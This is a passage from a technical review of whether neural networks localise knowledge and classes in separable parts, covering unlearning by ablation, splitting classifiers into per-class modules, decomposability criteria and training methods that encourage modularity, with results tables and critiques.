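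Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly kept the model from using them. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attempts to extract it. This is good evidence that some vectors hold knowledge that output tests can miss. It doesn't show that most concepts have such a vector, because the benchmark includes only concepts for which the researchers found one.

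Knowing the exact vector also seems to matter. Guo and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of this work, unlearning aimed at the MLP blocks containing the vectors failed to remove the remaining knowledge unless the method was given the answer in advance.

Image classifiers also provide some evidence for localisation when the aim is to forget particular training images instead of a class. The network should then perform like one that never trained on those images, which can still recognise many of them. When Tai and colleagues retrained and pruned a ResNet-18 without a random half of its training images, it misclassified 7.6% of that half. Their gradient-based score gave a similar error of 7.4%. Random scores gave 5.3% and equal scores for all channels gave 6.1%, so those networks still recognised the images better than the retrained network did. The differences are only one or two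 percentage points, but they come from a direct comparison with random scores, and for whole classes the same method had shown almost no benefit over ordinary pruning.

### Different locations and different tests

The two sides partly disagree because they locate different things. Guo and colleagues chose a range of early MLP layers and used it for every athlete. Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing can pick the best layer for each individual fact, and found that it can't. Both groups found tracing to be a poor guide, and both favour earlier MLP layers.

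Lee and colleagues' experiment doesn't contradict this either. They drew both the columns that held the data and the random columns from the whole model, so the two sets had a similar mix of early and late layers. The experiment could therefore test whether the exact columns matter, but not whether early layers are a better choice than late ones. LRP's ranking of weight rows likewise helped to choose layers but not the rows within them.

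The choice of test explains more of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues measured how easily the answers could be extracted, how well the model otherwise performed and, in one experiment, how closely its MLP outputs matched those of the ideal model. Hong and colleagues also checked whether the weights that encode a concept had changed. By that standard, every edit to random columns in Lee and colleagues' experiment had to fail, because the columns that had learned the data were kept frozen.

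Whether this counts as a failure depends on who will have access to the model. If users see only its answers, cancelling the information elsewhere may be enough, provided that it works for every way of asking. Information left in the original columns is a greater risk if the developer publishes the weights. A researcher could measure how much greater with Lee and colleagues' set-up, by editing either the original columns or random ones, then asking multiple-choice questions about the authors and probing for information that remains.

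## Reusing the part of a network assigned to a class

Extracting a class from a network is a stricter test of the weights assigned to it than deleting the class is. Deletion can work by changing almost any weights that cancel the class's effect, but an extracted part has to recognise the class without the rest of the network. The extraction only saves anything if most of the other weights can be left out.

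Most of the research comes from software engineering, where developers build programs from modules they can reuse, repair or replace separately. For a classifier, a module is a subset of the weights extracted to recognise one class or group of classes. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, give the example of Google Photos, which once labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google then suppressed that label and related ones such as "chimpanzee". With one module per class, developers could swap the faulty module for a better one without retraining the network.

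### One yes/no classifier per class

Pan and Rajan split a trained convolutional classifier in four steps:

1. Run training images of the class through the network. Switch off every position in every layer whose activation is zero or negative for all of these images.
2. Run about as many images from the other classes, and switch the positions they activate back on. Without this step, the module would assign every image to its own class.
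3. Keep the class's row in the output layer and average the rows of all other classes into one, so that the module answers only yes or no.
4. Work backwards from the output and switch off units that contribute only to the answer "no".

In a fully connected layer, switching off a unit removes its weights. In a convolutional layer, the same filter is applied at every position in the image, so removing its weights would switch it off everywhere. The module therefore keeps the convolutional filters and adds a list of positions where their output is set to zero, which makes it only partly a set of weights.

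The averaging in step 3 makes modules output "yes" too easily. Suppose a picture of a truck gives a logit of 9 for "truck", 7 for "car" and 0 for each of eight other classes. The car module outputs "yes" because 7 is higher than the average of the other nine logits, which is 1. The truck module also outputs "yes", so the modules have to vote on the final class.

The table compares each original network with its recombined modules. The last column gives the average overlap between a module and the whole network. Because a module is a subset of the network, this overlap equals the share of the network that the module keeps.

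| Network and data | Original accuracy | Recombined modules | Overlap with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 87.0% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 78.6% | 0.51 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 84.5% | 0.41 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 46.3% | 45.6% | 0.63 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 44.5% | 41.2% | 0.52 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 45.7% | 44.9% | 0.68 |
| ResNet-20, Tiny ImageNet | 33.2% | 32.6% | 0.75 |
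| ResNet-32, Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 31.5% | 0.72 |
| ResNet-56, Tiny ImageNet | 32.1% | 31.0% | 0.71 |

The loss averages only 1.8 points, but it depends on how much the modules keep. The six networks with an overlap of 0.63 or more lost at most 1.1 points, and the other three lost between 2.2 and 6.7.

Pan and Rajan also built two-class classifiers from pairs of modules. When both modules came from the same network, the classifier was on average 2.5 points more accurate than a new network trained on just the two classes. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of running the whole original network and comparing its logits for those two classes, so the gain may come entirely from that network's broader training rather than from splitting it.

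Combining modules from different networks worked less well. Pairs of modules, one for a CIFAR-10 class and one for a CIFAR-100 class, were 12.1 points less accurate than a newly trained network, probably because each module had learned to reject only the other classes in its own data set. Adjusting each module with images of the other module's class reduced the gap to 7.6 points. Within a data set, replacing a class's module with the same class's module from a more accurate network raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points on average.

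### Accuracy without separation

If the module for each class keeps most of the network, the modules' accuracy is not evidence that different classes use different weights. In the extreme case, each module is a copy of the whole network and compares its own class's logit with the highest of the others. Together, the copies give the same answer as the original on every image, even though no weights have been separated by class.

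Detecting this requires comparing modules. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the same calculation as the IoU in network dissection, but with weights or units in place of pixels. Two modules that each keep 75% of a network must share at least half of the network, so their Jaccard index is at least 0.5.

More recent methods for splitting finished networks have the same problem. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, tested one called GradSplitter, which uses gradients to search for the filters each class needs. They split a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and recombined its modules into classifiers for every selection of two to ten classes. Average accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 95.2% for the full network. But the average module contained 58.7% of the network's weights, and two modules had 55.3% of the network's weights in common, so about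 94% of a typical module was also in any other module. On CIFAR-100, GradSplitter also reduced accuracy, from 78.2% to 47.3%.

### Three conditions for a real decomposition

In April 2026, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, proposed that a network counts as decomposable only if its modules meet three conditions together:

- The recombined modules agree with the original network near its decision boundaries, where a small change to the input would change the answer.
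- No two modules overlap too much.
- Every module is substantially smaller than the network.

They measure closeness to a boundary by the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. If *F<sub>y</sub>* is the logit of the predicted class,

$$m(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x)$$

The test uses the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins. Changed answers on these inputs can fail to show up in test accuracy because the original network makes many of its mistakes there, so some of the changes correct old errors and offset new ones.

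Lee, Seong and colleagues set three thresholds: at most 10% disagreement on these inputs, a Jaccard index of at most 0.5 for every pair of modules, and at least 30% of the units removed from every module. They then learned one mask per class over the frozen network, with each mask removing half the units. The training data included inputs generated to lie almost exactly on a boundary.

They applied this to BERT models trained to sort texts into the 14 categories of DBPedia or the four of AG News. For comparison, they pruned the DBPedia model with Wanda.

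| Data and method | Disagreement near boundaries | Highest overlap | Meets all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, learned masks | 5.2% | 0.36 | yes |
| AG News, learned masks | 21.3% | 0.40 | no |
| DBPedia, Wanda on single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | no |
| DBPedia, Wanda on whole units | 38.0% | 0.99 | no |
| DBPedia, masks that start by favouring large weights | 12.7% | 0.92 | no |

Applied to single weights, Wanda preserves the decisions better than any other method in the table. It does so by selecting nearly the same weights for all 14 classes, which is almost exactly the trivial solution.

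Even the successful decomposition did not give a usable module for every class. When modules were measured separately, the median module's output differed from the original network's on 6.8% of the inputs near its boundary, but the worst module's differed on 51%, which is about chance level for a yes/no question. The other modules compensate when all 14 are combined, but not when someone extracts only that class.

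Two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer called DeiT, failed in every tested setting. Removing whole channels or units produced distinct modules but changed too many decisions. Removing individual weights could preserve the decisions, but only when the modules overlapped almost completely. Lee, Seong and colleagues conclude that language transformers store information about classes in sparse, separable parts, while vision models spread it over shared features.

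That contrast rests on one success, because one of the two language data sets also failed, and all the vision results come from a single data set. The verdicts also depend on the thresholds. With a 5% limit on disagreement, no model would pass, and with a 25% limit, BERT would pass on both language data sets. Lee, Seong and colleagues acknowledge that they used fixed thresholds and few models, and that AG News and DBPedia differ in more than the number of classes.

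The overlap of 0.36 is also weaker evidence of separation than it seems. Two random halves of the same set of units share a quarter of the units and together cover three quarters, so their expected Jaccard index is 0.33. The masks for different classes were therefore about as distinct as random selections. Changing only the starting scores of the masks raised the highest overlap to 0.92, so the overlap depends on the search as well as on the network. Learning two masks for the same class from different random seeds would be a useful control. If these also overlapped by only about 0.36, the low overlap between classes would reflect redundancy, with many different halves of the network able to perform the same task.

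The conditions also rely on counting units, but a network might separate its functions along directions that don't line up with single units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for this separation by dividing a layer's activations into one subspace per task. It does this either by grouping the units themselves or by first applying a rotation or another linear change of coordinates. It then trains a new linear readout on each subspace. A good readout would show that the subspace holds the information, but it would not show that the network uses it.

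### Training a network to come apart

All the methods so far split a network that ordinary training produced. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) distinguishes this from designing the modules before training, as in mixture-of-experts models, and from encouraging them to form during training. The last approach changes what training rewards. Two such methods use versions of the same loss:

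$$\text{loss} = E + \alpha\,(1 - S_{\text{same}}) + \beta\,S_{\text{diff}} + \gamma A$$

*E* is the classification error, and *A* is the total activation. *S<sub>same</sub>* is the average cosine similarity between the activations for two images of the same class, and *S<sub>diff</sub>* is the average for two images of different classes. Suppose a layer of three units outputs (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) for two images of dogs, and (0, 1, 2) for an image of a cat. The similarity between the two dog images is 1. The similarity between either dog image and the cat image is 0.2, because images of both classes activate the middle unit. Training can reduce the loss by making that unit inactive for one of the classes.

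*Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to convolutional filters. A small extra network for each layer computes a number between 0 and 1 for every filter and multiplies the filter's output by it. The two similarity terms in the loss compare lists of these numbers instead of the activations, and the loss omits the term for total activation. After training, a class's module consists of the filters whose number is above 0 on more than 90% of that class's training images.

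Average accuracy for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on two sets of small images was 93.3%, compared with 94.3% with ordinary training. The modules kept 21% of the filters on average, with a Jaccard index of 0.24 between modules. Training took about twice as long.

However, the modules don't work immediately after extraction. Qi and colleagues add a new output layer and fine-tune the selected modules for about five passes through the relevant training images. When Ngo and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, recombined VGG-16 modules averaged 47.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 6.8% on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that extraction discards the small networks that scaled the filters' outputs during training, so later layers receive activations of a different size than they did in training.

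Ngo and colleagues also found that these modules were much larger when they counted all the weights. In VGG-16, more than half the weights are in fully connected layers, which the method copies into every module. On CIFAR-10, the average module therefore contained 52% of the network's weights but only a small share of its filters.

Their own method, MODA (published at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026), applies the loss directly to the activations of both convolutional and fully connected layers. It needs no extra networks and increases training time by 33% on average. Across 15 combinations of network and dataset, accuracy averaged 83.7%, compared with 83.9% for ordinary training. The largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

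A MODA module contains the units that are active on at least 90% of its class's training images. Without retraining, recombined modules from one network were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. The next table shows how distinct the modules were. The Jaccard index in the last column is approximate because it is calculated from the average size and overlap.

| Network and data | Average module, share of weights | Shared by two modules, share of weights | Jaccard index |
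|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 3.4% | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.51 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 22.7% | 14.6% | 0.47 |
| VGG-16, 100 ImageNet classes | 8.8% | 7.7% | 0.78 |
| MobileNet, 100 ImageNet classes | 84.3% | 79.8% | 0.90 |
| ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet classes | 98.2% | 97.4% | 0.98 |

On the small CIFAR images, the modules are small and fairly distinct, and the separation comes from the later layers. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, two modules shared more than 99% of the weights in the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in the last three.

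On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, the separation between modules mostly disappears. Each ResNet-18 module is nearly the entire network, which explains why recombining the modules preserves accuracy. Each VGG-16 module contains only 8.8% of the weights, but shares nearly nine tenths of them with any other module. All seven rows would look successful if judged by accuracy alone.

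Moving a module into a different network also requires some training. Ngo and colleagues replaced one class's logit in a weak network with the logit from a better network's module, then trained a small calibration layer for three to five passes to make the logits comparable. Accuracy on the replaced class rose by 12 points on average. Some of this gain may come from the calibration layer, since accuracy on the other classes also rose, by 6.8 points, in networks that had been trained too briefly.

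### Modules for groups of classes

A module per class may be too fine a division when related classes need the same features. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, let a network form its own groups. They divide a layer of 512 units into four blocks, and for each image only the block with the strongest activation stays on. If *q(x)* lists the probabilities of choosing each block for image *x*, *q̄* is their average over a batch of *B* images, and *H* is entropy, training also minimises

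$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q(x_i)) - H(\bar q)$$

The first term favours a clear choice of block for each image, and the second favours equal use of the blocks, since otherwise one block could handle every image. This term doesn't use class labels, but classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, ended up in the same block about three times as often as expected by chance.

The network was slightly less accurate than one trained in the ordinary way, reaching 57.8% rather than 58.8% on 100 ImageNet classes. But removal experiments gave mixed evidence on how specialised the blocks were. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the block it used most, removed one block at a time, and compared how much accuracy fell on that block's classes with how much it fell on all the others.

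| Layer and training | Loss on own classes (points) | Loss on other classes (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hidden layer, competing blocks | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Second hidden layer, ordinary training | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Third hidden layer, competing blocks | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Third hidden layer, ordinary training | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second hidden layer, the difference was hardly larger than in an ordinary network divided into four arbitrary blocks. Competition had a clear effect only in the third layer.

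Whether a block works alone depends on how the network was trained. When all blocks stayed on during training, they still developed preferences for certain classes, but the network did poorly with only one block on. Training with a single active block fixed this, but the network then did poorly with all blocks on. A network with competing blocks in two layers reached 59.4% with one block active per layer, but only 36.2% with all of them active. Blocks that work separately can therefore interfere when combined. They also aren't complete classifiers, because the method divided at most three layers into blocks and left the rest of the network shared.

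Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, extend the approach to language models and make the sharing explicit. They divide the weights into groups, such as the weights of one attention head or a block of MLP units. Each group belongs partly to a shared module and partly to modules for domains such as law or mathematics, in proportions that add up to 1. If gradients from different domains point in similar directions during training, the group's proportion in the shared module increases. If one domain produces most of the gradient and the other domains' gradients point in different directions, the proportion in that domain's module increases. Gradient routing also directs updates to particular weights, but the designer chooses which ones.

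On average, the resulting models predicted text better than models trained normally on the same data, and they beat the best competing method in 9 of 12 comparisons on separate tests.

In Qwen3-8B, removing a domain's module raised the loss by 0.156 on that domain and by 0.011 on the others, increasing perplexity by about 17% and 1%. With random, fixed assignments and the same training rule, perplexity increased by about 4% and 1%. The learned assignments were therefore much more specific than the random ones, although the random groups still specialised a little because the rule gave them extra updates from their domain.

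A 17% increase in perplexity leaves most of the model's ability in the domain intact, so much of that ability must lie in the shared module or in other domains' modules. Meng, Tang and Wong mainly tested removal. Someone who wanted a smaller model for legal text would need the reverse experiment, which keeps only the legal and shared modules and measures how well they work.
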